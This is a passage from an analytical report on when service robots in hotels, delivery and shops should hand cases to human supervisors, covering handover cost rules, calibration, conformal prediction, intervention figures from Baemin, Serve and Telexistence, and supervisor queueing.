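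Agia (2026) argues in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that everyday places are so varied and changeable that a robot will eventually handle some situation badly, however much data it has learned from. The policies Agia discusses are neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They can fail when the lighting, the shape of an object or the wording of a request changes, so a situation that looks ordinary to staff can be unusual for the robot.

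None of this proves that a person would do better. A night clerk may never have seen a bankrupt company's booking either, so the argument for handing the case to a person depends on the clerk being able to ring the company, ask a colleague or work out what the hotel would want. Because language models can do some of that reasoning too, the clerk's advantage is probably greater with a physical problem, such as a suitcase whose handle has come off, than with one the guest can explain in words.

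### Errors over many steps

A robot that is very reliable at each step can still be unreliable over a whole job. If the steps are independent and a single error ruins the job, a robot that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. For a 20-step job, the robot succeeds 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 98% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable.

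Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find that the longest job a system can complete with success rate s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job. At 99.9%, the length rises to 693 steps.

Real systems break the formula's assumptions in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first step, but more than half of its runs had an error within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes afterwards, so one error can lead to others and make long jobs go worse than the formula predicts. Models that reason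 at length before answering did not have this problem.

However, a robot may catch and correct its own mistakes. Suppose it gets 99% of steps right and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes in time. Its effective accuracy is then 99.9% per step, which raises its chance of completing the 20-step job correctly from 82% to 98%. Guests can also raise effective accuracy by pointing out mistakes, such as the wrong name on the screen.

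Many steps also have no lasting consequences. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a software agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the agent, which renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A check-in involves dozens of small movements and sentences, but the hotel mainly has to worry about the payment and the key.

The evidence that errors compound in physical movements is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that accumulated error greatly affected robot control policies trained on 100 demonstrations, but only modestly affected those trained on 200 to 1,000.

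People's errors compound too. A clerk who got each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, and never noticed a mistake, would get nearly one check-in in five wrong. The length of a job is therefore a good reason to have a person check the few steps that are hard to undo, rather than do the whole job.

### What a mistake costs, and the handover rule

A person's time costs money, so a hotel's rule for handing over cases should weigh how much better a person would do against the cost of their time.

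Let p be the chance that the robot is right and q the chance that the person is right. Let L be the loss from an error, and h the cost of the person's time and the guest's wait. If the robot decides, the expected loss is L(1 − p). If the person decides, the expected cost is h + L(1 − q). Handing over is cheaper when

h + L(1 − q) < L(1 − p),

which simplifies to

**L(q − p) > h.**

The left side is the loss the person can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the cost of involving them.

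To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose each handover to a person costs $3. If a robot gives a guest wrong directions to the lifts, the guest wastes a short walk, which we value at $2. Even if the robot were always wrong and the person always right, a handover would save only $2, so the robot should always answer these questions itself. Giving out a key to somebody else's room is much worse, so let the loss from that mistake, L, be $1,000. If the robot is right 99% of the time and the person 99.9%, a handover saves an average of $1,000 × 0.009, or $9. After the $3 handover cost, the hotel is $6 better off on average, so the robot should pass key requests to a person.

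The robot might well be worse at giving directions than at handling keys, but it would still give the directions. Under this rule, a case is "hard" when the person's advantage multiplied by the stakes is large, even if the robot almost always gets the task right.

Equivalently, the robot should hand over when p is below q − h/L, which is 99.6% for the room key. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of software agents built on language models, derives a similar threshold of 1 − (labour cost / error cost). It leaves out q, in effect assuming that the human is always right, and would give 99.7% for the key. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the helper's reliability and also counts the cost of letting the junior system finish, so a slow robot should hand over sooner. If the robot needed another two minutes for the key, and the guest's wait cost $2, the threshold would rise to 99.8%.

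In a real hotel, h and q change during the evening. If several guests need help at once and the wait pushes h up to $10, handing the key decision to the supervisor costs more than the $9 it saves, even though the robot is no better than before. If a tired supervisor's accuracy drops from 99.9% to 99.2%, the expected saving falls from $9 to $2, and again the robot should keep the case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing the machine with the human's current reliability instead of a fixed average.

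Waiting too long to bring in a person can make a case take longer and lower the quality of service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where employees took over some chats from an AI system. When they took over because of a technical limit of the system, the chats lasted 19.1% longer than comparable ones that people had handled throughout, and the quality was about the same. When they took over after the customer had become upset, the chats lasted 40.8% longer and the employees were much less able to restore the quality. The experiment covered only written chats, but a hotel guest who is already upset with a reception robot is probably no easier to calm down.

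People who look after robots already make this kind of calculation informally. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) describes two small humanoids that answered questions about parking and directions at a university's front desk in 2019. Their gesture software had a rare fault, and the person in charge judged it less trouble to reset the robot and put it back to work than to take it out of service for a proper repair. This was sensible because so little was at stake, but the same fault in a robot that carried hot soup would call for a different decision.

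### Decisions that need authority

The handover rule is based on the assumption that a decision is either right or wrong, which isn't true of some requests. Suppose a guest asks the hotel to waive a $50 cancellation fee because of a funeral. The robot can check the booking and perhaps the date of the funeral, but no fact determines whether the hotel should give up the money. The hotel authorizes certain people to make that choice.

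Refusing a guest is similar but more serious. When a drunk man wants a room at midnight, the clerk has to weigh the other guests' sleep against what may happen to him outside. Even if a robot could predict the manager's decision very accurately, the man may still want to argue with somebody who can change it, and the owner will still want to know who is responsible if it turns out badly. In some cases the law also requires a human decision.

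This argument has limits, because managers can delegate. A hotel can program its robot to waive any fee under $20 once per guest, and the manager who approved that limit answers for it. Machines already refuse customers routinely, as when a car-park barrier stays down or a booking site rejects an expired card, and few customers expect a manager to review each case. Authority therefore requires that a person sets the rules and that customers can reach someone to object. A person needs to decide an individual case only when the decision is serious and depends on circumstances the rules don't cover.

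The supervisor also needs time to decide. Someone who approves 300 refusals in a shift, spending a few seconds on each, has the authority to decide but uses hardly any judgement.

### When a robot is wrong and sure

To use the handover rule, a robot has to estimate how likely it is to be right about the case in front of it. The rule works only if that estimate is well calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) gives the standard definition, which is that a robot's success rate should match its confidence. For example, it should succeed in 80% of the trials for which it reports 80% confidence.

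Suppose the robot that issues room keys reports 99.9% confidence but is right only 99% of the time. Its reported confidence matches the supervisor's accuracy, so a handover appears to gain nothing and the robot keeps every case. Over 1,000 keys it makes about ten mistakes, which cost $10,000. The supervisor would have cost $4,000, made up of $3,000 in time and $1,000 for one mistake. The robot's overconfidence therefore costs $6,000, and it triggers no alert because the alert depends on the same faulty estimate. An underconfident robot also wastes money. If it is right 99.9% of the time but reports 95%, it hands over every key at $3 each and gains nothing.

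Most of the benefit of asking for help comes from knowing which cases to ask about, and even good calibration does not guarantee that. A robot that reports 99% confidence for every key, and is right 99% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a risky key from a safe one. The supervisor has to handle all 1,000 keys, at a cost of $4,000. A second robot has the same average accuracy but can sort its cases. It reports 99.99% confidence for 900 keys and about 90% for the other 100, and its accuracy in each group matches its confidence. It hands over only the 100 doubtful keys, which reduces the total cost, including occasional mistakes, to about $490.

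Zollo and Zemel tested four robot models on simulated tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack, with 500 trials for each set of tasks. In the models they tracked through a task, calibration improved until about the halfway point, then levelled off or got worse. This was partly because the confidence figure came from the robot's choice of its next movement. A robot that has already knocked the bottle over may still have a high confidence figure for its next gripper movement. The researchers also reworded each instruction in 20 ways and averaged the confidence figures, which cut one measure of calibration error by up to about 40%. They say much more work is needed before their findings apply to real robots.

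A separate monitor can catch some failures that the robot's own confidence doesn't reveal. Agia describes a two-part monitor called Sentinel. One part checks whether the robot's planned movements keep changing from one moment to the next, a sign of erratic behaviour. The other uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, to check video of the robot for progress on the task. Together they detected over 97% of failures in a set of simulated and real tasks. Setting up Sentinel requires only recordings of successful runs and a description of the task, so nobody has to predict the failures.

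People nearby can also correct a robot that is confident but wrong, if they have a way to do so. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) tested a feedback button in a simulated restaurant where customers changed their orders. The robots completed more tasks with the button than without it.

### Asking for help at a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a rule with a known error rate. The robot draws up a shortlist of possible actions, long enough to contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. It acts if the shortlist has one entry and asks a person to choose if there are several.

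The hotel from the earlier example could set this up with 99 past cases for which staff have recorded the right answer. For each case, it notes the score that the robot's software gave to that answer. It then sorts the 99 scores from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.30, every option that scores at least 0.30 goes on the shortlist. When a guest called Johansson arrives and two bookings score 0.55 and 0.35, both are on the list and the robot asks. If they score 0.90 and 0.05, it goes ahead with the first.

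The method works because a new case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of old ones. With 99 old scores, there are 100 possible places for the new one, and in 90 of them the right answer reaches the cut-off. This holds even if the scores are inaccurate, but poor scores make the shortlists longer, so the robot asks more often.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to robots that plan with language models. Its system, KnowNo, has a language model propose four next steps, adds "an option not listed here" and scores all five. For jobs with several steps, it calibrates on whole sequences and uses the lowest score in each, because one bad step can spoil the result.

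The user chooses an error rate ε, and the robot is guaranteed to complete at least a share 1 − ε of new tasks. This guarantee holds with 99% probability over the choice of calibration cases, of which Ren and colleagues used 400. It also requires that the new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, that the person gives correct help, and that the robot can carry out the step it has chosen.

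In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes but was told only some of them. The target was 75% success, and the arm achieved 74% over 50 trials, compared with 38% when it could not ask for help. However, it asked for help in 92% of the trials. A target success rate therefore doesn't show how much work is left for the supervisor.

In a second experiment, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen with a target of 85%. It chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out its plans. KnowNo's guarantee covered the choice of action, not the grasping and carrying.

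Later systems have tried to close this gap. *SAFE* (2025) uses the internal signals of a robot's control model to compute a running failure score. When the score passes a threshold set by conformal prediction, the robot aborts the task or a person takes over. The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) can ask for two kinds of help. It predicts the results of several possible movements, and a vision-language model picks the one that fits the request. If several fit, the robot asks a question, such as which bin the cup should go in. If none fits, it asks a person to steer the arm.

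Having the robot ask a question when that is enough keeps h low. In tests with real cups and blocks where the robot asked questions, people had to intervene in 5% to 6% of steps, counting each question as one step. They intervened in 6% to 10% of steps when they watched the robot and decided for themselves when to step in.

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) let the user choose the failure rate for the whole task, including the robot's movements. They run the robot on calibration tasks with different confidence thresholds, keep the thresholds that pass a statistical test, and choose the one at which the robot needs the least help. The robot met its target in 11 of 12 simulated settings. Its success rate was 72.0%, against 65.5% for a robot that asked for help equally often but at random moments, so the timing of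 its requests was useful.

These results are still far from what a hotel would need. The target success rates ranged from 35% to 80%, and the robots asked for help at 21% to 49% of decision points on average, depending on the model. The "expert" that helped them was another trained program. A person answering at half of all decision points would in effect be teleoperating the robot.

All these guarantees weaken when conditions change. A hotel that calibrates its robot in February, mostly on business travellers, may have families with group bookings in August. The new cases are no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the old ranking, and the guaranteed 90% could drop to 70%. The method does not detect this drop. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists further causes on real robots, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in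 how operators behave. Data from a robot are also correlated from one moment to the next, which violates the assumption even when conditions stay the same.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) finds the same weakness in medicine when a system moves to a different clinic or the mix of diagnoses changes. It also points out that the guarantee applies to the average, not to each kind of case. This is a serious limitation for a front desk, because if 5% of check-ins are unusual, a robot could get every one of them wrong and still meet a 95% target.

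A hotel can reduce both problems by calibrating often, and separately for each kind of decision. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends separate calibration for decisions with different failure costs. Otherwise, a few wrongly issued keys would barely change an error rate that also counts a thousand correct answers about breakfast. The work is manageable for common cases. Ren and colleagues took between an hour and a half and four hours to label 400 examples. For rare cases, the hotel may not have even ten examples, so the guarantee is hardest to obtain for the decisions where the robot most needs help.

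### Whether better models will empty the queue

One objection is that robots are improving quickly, so the cases that go to people today will soon stop coming. The handover rule supports this objection, because the saving L(q − p) shrinks to zero as p approaches q, however high the stakes. In the room-key example, handovers are no longer worthwhile once the robot's accuracy reaches 99.6%, and they do harm if the robot becomes more accurate than the supervisor.

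Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% also makes jobs ten times as long feasible. Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps of their adding task in one go, while some earlier models without extended reasoning failed at four. Help from people can also reduce the need for later help. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the robot stored each correction and consulted it later. It asked for help less often in later rounds while its success rate rose, though it needed a fresh calibration after every update.

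One reply is that employers will respond to better robots by giving them riskier work. Suppose a hotel robot now issues keys as reliably as its supervisor, so the hotel lets it change group bookings, where a mistake costs $20,000. If the robot gets 99.8% of these changes right and the supervisor 99.9%, handing one over saves $20 on average in avoided mistakes and costs $3, so these cases still go to the supervisor. Employers may also buy more robots. If each robot needs help a tenth as often but the supervisor looks after ten times as many, the queue is as long as before.

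This reply is a forecast about employers, and there is little direct evidence for it yet. China Eastern's trial of a robot that sells cabin upgrades shows that companies are willing to let robots handle transactions, but not that they keep giving robots riskier decisions as accuracy improves. The reply also applies only up to a point, because a hotel has a limited number of kinds of risky decision, and if robots eventually match people at all of them, there will be nothing riskier to assign.

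The other reply is that decisions about authority do not depend on p, so they would still go to people even if robots became more accurate. This is correct, but it covers fairly few cases. Few guests are refused a room, and managers can turn many fee waivers into rules that a robot applies.

The objectors are therefore probably right about any particular routine task, such as matching a misspelled name to a booking, but they are wrong that the whole queue will disappear as a result. Employers have a reason to pair people with robots as long as people remain better at some high-stakes tasks. Even after that, somebody still has to hear guests who want to dispute a refusal. That could be one duty manager for a whole hotel chain, who would get far fewer calls per robot than supervisors do today.

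## Operating logs: how often people step in

The best published figures on how often people step in come from robots that deliver groceries and meals along pavements and robots that restock drinks in shops. No intervention rate was given for any of the hotel and restaurant deployments described above. The street and shop figures are a rough substitute, and they are more useful for robots that carry trays than for reception robots.

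### Baemin's delivery robots in Seoul

Woowa Brothers, which runs the Korean food-delivery platform Baemin, has used robots to deliver groceries from one store in Seoul's Gangnam district since February 2025. In December 2026 it announced that the robots were covering 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. Lee (2026) also reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that remote interventions per delivery had fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. One supervisor can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start.

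These are the company's own figures, but they come from a paid service that has run for almost two years, so they are better evidence than a trial would be. One person can apparently supervise all of Woowa's street robots, but there are only a little over 20, and nobody has tested whether the same person could manage 40.

Most of those robots are also standing still at any given moment, so supervising 20 of them alone is a lighter job than it sounds. The fleet drives about 7,000 km a month and works 14 hours a day. At an assumed walking pace of 5 km/h (the robots may go faster or slower), that is 1,400 hours of driving spread over 420 hours of service, so on average only three or four robots are moving at once. More will be moving at busy times, and a robot waiting at a crossing may need attention too.

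Woowa attributes the gains to having supervisors step in only when the system assigns them a specific task because a robot needs help, instead of watching every robot continuously. A hotel chain would probably want the same arrangement, but nobody is watching when a robot makes a mistake without raising an alert. The change may also have lowered the intervention count by itself, since people who watch a camera feed all day sometimes take over from a robot that didn't need help.

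The 99.2% figure doesn't measure how difficult each stretch was. At 7,000 km a month, the remaining 0.8% is about 56 km, and those kilometres are probably harder than usual. If a robot travels 400 metres along empty pavement and a person then steers it 10 metres around a badly parked lorry, the person has covered 2.4% of the distance but handled the only difficult part of the trip.

A share of distance doesn't give the number of interventions either. If each one covered 20 metres, 56 km would mean 2,800 interventions a month, or nearly seven an hour across the fleet. If each covered 200 metres, there would be one every hour and a half. A supervisor who only approves a crossing while the robot waits at the kerb adds no distance, so a log kept in kilometres could miss that work.

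Interventions per delivery is a more useful measure, but Woowa has given only the relative change. A fall to an eighth could mean going from eight interventions per delivery to one, or from 0.8 to 0.1. An employer would need many more staff in the first case.

The total amount of human help has probably gone up. The robots' monthly distance has risen 125-fold from 56 km at launch, and the average distance per order has risen by 17%, which implies roughly 107 times as many deliveries. Since each delivery now involves an eighth as many interventions, supervisors would step in about 13 times as often per month as at launch. This is a rough estimate, partly because the launch month may have been short. But it fits the earlier argument that employers may respond to better robots by giving them more work.

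In August 2026, Kim Byung-oh, the head of Woowa's robotics laboratory, told 전 (2026), in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*, that the robots did about 99% of their driving alone and that the company was still working to reduce the other 1%. If this figure and the 99.2% figure are both exact, the human share fell by a fifth in under four months, but "about 99%" could easily have been 99.2% already.

Room delivery is the hotel or restaurant job closest to this one. In both, the robot carries goods along a known route and the customer takes them out of a compartment. Streets are harder to navigate than hotel corridors, but the customers do part of the delivery themselves by coming down to the ground floor. Kim said nearly 60% of them collect their order within a minute, but acknowledged that others hesitate to order because they would have to go downstairs.

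Woowa plans to have robots deliver to apartment doors in Seoul next year, according to *Baemin's delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (Lim, 2026). The robots would then have to deal with lifts and corridors, so figures from that service would be much more useful to a hotel. They would still be of little use for assessing reception work, where guests expect the robot to understand a request and sometimes to make a decision.

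### Serve's robots in American cities

Serve Robotics, which delivers restaurant meals by pavement robot in the United States, is a much larger test case. The company says it met its goal of deploying more than 2,000 robots in 2025. If all of them were out at once and each supervisor looked after 20, it would need more than 100 supervisors on duty.

In December 2026 Serve announced a navigation model that replaces hand-written rules with a single policy learned from camera and laser-scanner data. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that the early rollout cut interventions by a third and raised the robots' speed by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places. Rojas is careless with at least one other number, putting the fleet in 150 cities, whereas Scott (2026), in *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ: SERV) Bets NVIDIA DRIVE Deal*, gives more than 150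 neighbourhoods in 20 cities.

It is unclear from what level interventions fell by a third. BTW Media, a technology news site, had already complained in mid-2026 that Serve did not disclose how often its robots need remote assistance, and that frequent help would use up the savings on couriers. It also matters whether the drop is per kilometre or per hour. If interventions fell by a third per kilometre and the robots now drive 50% faster, each robot needs help as often per hour of driving as before, so the supervisor is just as busy. A one-third drop per hour would reduce the supervisor's work.

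*Robotics and Edge AI*, a page by NVIDIA, the chipmaker that supplies Serve, reports that Serve's robots have made more than 100,000 deliveries with a completion rate of 99.8%. This older figure doesn't show how often a person helped, though it is easy to confuse with an intervention rate.

Passers-by also help the robots, but this doesn't appear in anyone's log. Rojas mentions researchers who studied online videos of delivery robots and saw seven pedestrians push a stuck robot.

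### Shelf-stocking robots and their supervisors in Manila

Telexistence, a Tokyo company, has robot arms that restock drinks in Japanese convenience shops under the supervision of workers in the Philippines. The news site Rest of World described the arrangement in October 2025. According to an extract published by Human Progress, around 60 young people in an office building in Manila's financial district monitor robots in the back rooms of more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson shops around the clock. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to pick it up. This is an escalation followed by teleoperation, whereas with ANA's avatar robots an employee conducts every conversation.

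The robots need help about 4% of the time, and each worker manages up to 50 of them, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*, a summary of the same report. These two figures are hard to reconcile. If "4% of the time" is literal, 50 working robots would need two people's full attention at any moment. The figure might instead mean 4% of drinks. NVIDIA, which supplies Telexistence, cites an estimate that a busy shop restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day. At 1,000 drinks, there would be 40 failures a day per shop and 2,000 across 50 shops, so one worker would have 43 seconds for each, even working around the clock.

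The number of staff suggests a lower ratio in practice. Sixty people each working 40 hours a week can fill about 14 seats around the clock. If every shop has one robot, each person on duty looks after about 21 of the 300. Fifty is then probably the most one worker handles in a quiet period, and many shops must sell fewer than 1,000 drinks a day.

These figures don't suggest that the robots now need less help. In 2022 NVIDIA reported that the robots restocked over 98% of drinks automatically, which would leave about 2% for people, roughly half the share reported three years later. The robots may not have become worse, though. The later figure could be a share of time rather than drinks, and the earlier one may have come from a few well-prepared shops.

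Restocking is very different from receiving guests or waiting at tables. Telexistence describes it as heavy labour in chilled back rooms, where the robot handles standard bottles and cans and meets no customers. A dropped can may be left for several minutes without inconveniencing anyone. The case is more informative about the supervisors, because a hotel chain could easily hire the same kind of office to supervise its own robots.

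These workers earn between $250 and $315 a month, about as much as a call-centre agent in the Philippines. When Telexistence recruited for the job in Japan in 2022, it offered at least 1,450 yen an hour (SoraNews24, 2022). That was about $11 at the time, or about $1,800 for a 160-hour month, so the workers in Manila earn roughly a sixth as much.

Steering a robot through a headset can cause cybersickness, which feels like seasickness and comes from seeing movement that the body does not feel. Continuous driving is also tiring. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper about navigation in cities, gives fatigue, lower efficiency and safety concerns as the reasons for letting software share the task. The Manila workers drive only when something has gone wrong, so they should tire less from steering, but they spend long stretches watching.

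Telexistence's remote workers also have reason to worry about their jobs, because they are in effect training their replacements. The company has collected extensive data from them and is passing it to a San Francisco startup that builds fully autonomous robots, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* (2025).

It is hard to find out how many people are in this position. An economist quoted in Newsbytes.PH's *PH needs better data to track workers behind AI boom, says economist* (2026) says the Philippines needs more detailed labour data to identify the workers who support the AI industry. Without that data, most information about their pay and health comes from employers and journalists' visits.

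### How long a robot waits for its supervisor

When one supervisor helps many robots one at a time, some robots can wait a long time even if the supervisor's average workload looks comfortable. This happens because calls for help arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others.

Suppose one supervisor looks after N robots, each robot calls c times an hour, and an average call lasts s minutes. The share of time that the supervisor is busy is

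**ρ = N × c × s / 60.**

The standard formula for the average wait before the supervisor answers is

**wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ).**

The formula assumes that calls arrive at random at a steady average rate, that robots call independently of one another, that the supervisor takes calls in order, and that call lengths vary a lot, with many short calls and a few long ones. Then a calling robot has on average ρ/(1 − ρ) calls ahead of it, including the one in progress, and each takes another s minutes on average.

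If a supervisor handles two-minute calls from 20 robots and each robot calls once every two hours, the supervisor gets ten calls an hour and is busy a third of the time. The average wait is 2 × (1/3)/(2/3), or one minute. If each robot calls 1.2 times an hour, the supervisor is busy 80% of the time and the average wait is 2 × 0.8/0.2, or eight minutes. The average wait is therefore eight times as long with 2.4 times the workload. About 6% of calls wait more than five minutes in the first case, and nearly half in the second.

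Real fleets differ from the formula in two ways that shorten the wait. If every call took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long. A robot that is already waiting also can't call again, which matters in a fleet of only 20. The last column of the table allows for this by counting calls for each hour a robot is working.

| Calls per robot per hour | Supervisor busy, by the simple formula | Average wait, by the simple formula | Average wait in a fleet of exactly 20 |
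|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 1 minute | 0.9 minutes |
| 0.8 | 53% | 2.3 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 1.2 | 80% | 8 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 1.4 | 93% | 28 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 1.8 | More calls than one person can take | Grows without limit | 8.1 minutes |

The waits in the last column are shorter because robots stuck in the queue have stopped serving anyone. At 1.8 calls an hour, four or five of the 20 robots are out of action at any moment.

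Calls also bunch together. Suppose the robots call once every two hours for most of a 14-hour day, but 1.8 times an hour during the two busiest hours. The wait is then around eight minutes in those two hours, which are also the hours with the most customers. In a hotel this would be the late afternoon, when guests check in. Over the whole day the supervisor is busy only about 41% of the time, so a manager who looked only at that average might miss these waits and decide to add more robots.

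Waits are even longer when many robots stop for the same reason. If a network fault stops all 20 robots at once and each needs two minutes of attention, one at a time, the last one waits 38 minutes.

Employers can shorten the queue by pooling supervisors. Two supervisors who share 40 robots have the same workload per person as one supervisor with 20. But if supervisors are busy 80% of the time, the average wait under the simple formula falls from eight minutes to about three and a half, because one long call no longer blocks every robot behind it. A hotel chain could also share supervisors between time zones, so that check-in hours in one city coincide with quiet hours in another. A single hotel with five robots can do neither, unless it buys supervision from a company that serves many hotels.

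The acceptable wait for a supervisor depends on the robot's job. If a delivery robot waits eight minutes at a kerb, the groceries arrive late, but a guest left standing at a reception robot for eight minutes after a long flight will probably have gone to look for an employee. A supervision ratio that works on Gangnam's pavements could therefore be far too high for a front desk, even if reception robots called for help no more often. The calls would probably also take longer, since a supervisor has to talk to the guest as well as understand the robot's situation.

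### Whether the backup is temporary

Robot companies tend to present human backup as a step toward full autonomy. Critics consider it a lasting cost that customers don't see.

The companies' best evidence is Woowa's record, in which interventions per delivery fell to an eighth of their earlier level in under two years. That is a large improvement, even allowing for the change in monitoring. One plausible mechanism is that robots learn from the interventions. The American delivery company Coco says it is developing algorithms that do this directly, so each time a person takes over, the robots get an example of how to handle a similar case. If this works, the most common problems will disappear first, and human interventions will reduce the need for later ones.

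Critics can point out that companies have been announcing this transition for years. Serve already described its robots as fully autonomous in January 2022, as Robotics 24/7's *Serve Robotics Launches Level 4 Autonomous Robots for Sidewalk Deliveries* (2022) reported. Almost five years later, Serve is announcing a one-third cut in interventions, which means people were still stepping in. But the 2022 claim was only that some deliveries in certain mapped areas would run without a human in the loop, according to a report reposted by Alliance of CEOs, a membership group for executives. Serve argued that safety should not depend on a perfect mobile connection and a remote driver who never makes mistakes, a standard a robot can meet even if it still calls someone when it is stuck.

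New places also bring new problems. For example, Serve's co-founder MJ Burk Chun told Lichtenberg (2025), in *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares*, that robots struggled with the move from Los Angeles to Miami Beach. If a move between two American cities causes trouble, a company that keeps expanding will keep meeting cases its robots haven't learned. Woowa's plan to enter apartment buildings could have the same effect. This supports the critics only while companies are expanding, because a robot that stays in one hotel for five years should meet new problems less often, or not at all.

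Employment figures support the critics less than they appear to. Astro Robotics, which supplies the Manila workers, had just over 30 employees controlling robots in December 2023, according to Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023). About 60 people were doing the work in 2025. The workforce roughly doubled, but without the number of robots at both dates, one can't tell whether each robot needed more or less help. Fortune reported in August 2026 that call-centre employment in the Philippines had kept growing despite AI. But call-centre work is a different job, and employment there may have grown more because companies moved work abroad than because of the software's limits.

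Humanoids may create more of this work before they reduce it. Near Shenzhen, workers at the startup IO-AI Tech wear headsets and motion-tracking gear to control humanoids remotely for factories and convenience shops, according to *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job*, a news report reposted by the University of Georgia. Because a person operates the robot throughout, a business that replaced its wheeled carriers with such humanoids would need more human labour per robot.

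Some companies disclose that people back up their robots, so the charge that they hide it is only partly fair. Serve Robotics says on its website that trained remote operators can step in when safety requires it. A Japanese shop that rents a Telexistence robot pays a monthly fee that includes the remote workers, according to South China Morning Post's *Robot shelf-stackers replace human workers at FamilyMart stores in Japan*, so the shop knows it is paying for them. At the avatar café in Tokyo, the remote staff are the reason to visit, and Tokyo Updates' *An Experimental Café in Nihombashi where Avatar Robots Facilitate Human Connections* reports an overwhelmingly positive response. But buyers and investors usually can't see how much human help the robots get, which determines whether the robots save any labour.

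The cost of that help depends largely on where the supervisors live. Keeping one supervisor on duty around the clock takes a little over four full-time workers. At the top Manila wage, this costs about $1,300 a month, or $66 per robot if each supervisor looks after 20. At the Japanese rate advertised in 2022, it would cost more than $8,000 a month, or over $400 per robot. These figures exclude the office, equipment and management. With only two robots per supervisor, as Woowa had at the start, the Japanese cost would exceed $4,000 per robot per month, and the robot would be hard to justify as a way to save wages.

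Cheap supervision also weakens the incentive to get rid of it. If better software could halve the need for supervisors, it would save $33 per robot per month at Manila wages. A company with 300 robots might well decide that the engineering wasn't worth the money, but one with 100,000 would save over $3 million a month, which would easily justify the work.

Supervisors cannot be the main reason that Serve loses money. Scott reports that Serve expects 2026 revenue of $12 million and adjusted operating expenses of $150 million. Even 100 supervisor seats, staffed around the clock at $20 an hour, would cost about $17.5 million a year. That is still more than the company's entire expected revenue, so cutting interventions by a third would be worthwhile.

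Serve is turning Serve Link, the system that connects its robots to supervisors, into a product. It combines mobile, wifi and satellite connections to keep vehicles in contact with remote computers and human operators. Scott reports that other developers can now build it into machines for construction, mining and trucking. Customers are due to start using it in production in 2027. Serve therefore expects a market for human backup for some years, even as its own robots need less of it.

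On the evidence so far, each delivery will probably need less and less human help, as the companies claim, but the critics are probably right that the total amount of help will not fall soon, because fleets are growing faster than intervention rates are dropping. Lionel Robert, a robotics professor quoted by Outsource Accelerator, expects a lasting mixture of people, robots and AI. For a hotel with a fixed number of robots, the rate per robot matters more than the industry's total, and Woowa's experience gives some reason to expect that rate to fall. The hotel would have to keep its own log to find out, preferably recording every call, how long the guest waited and how long the supervisor took.

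## Public trials and benchmarks: which tasks fail

Operating logs can show how often people step in, but companies rarely publish what the robot was doing when they did. Public trials and benchmarks are more useful for learning which tasks fail, because spectators see the mistakes or researchers write them down. They are a poor guide to how often a robot would fail in ordinary service, since the organizers choose the tasks and most runs are short.

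### Agibot's 24-hour shift in a Shanghai shop

On 2 November 2026, six Agibot robots began work in a Shanghai convenience store that stayed open to customers. They worked from 10 a.m. until 10 a.m. the next day, according to 人民網日本語版's *エンボディドAIロボットが上海のコンビニで「試験勤務」* (2026). More than two million people watched online, according to IT之家's *6 台智元机器人直播在便利店 24 小时打工，4 台成功“转正”* (2026). All six were G2 models, which have a torso and arms on a wheeled base. One greeted customers, one fetched and packed goods, one patrolled and restocked the shelves, one made coffee, one ran the till and heated food, and one cleared tables.

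Agibot presented the shift as a probation period. The robots had to get through a lunch rush, an evening rush, a night without a human shop manager and a breakfast rush (新智元, *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸*, 2026). The criteria were time on duty, number of services, performance across the four periods and customers' ratings. Four robots passed, but the shelf patroller and the cleaner did not.

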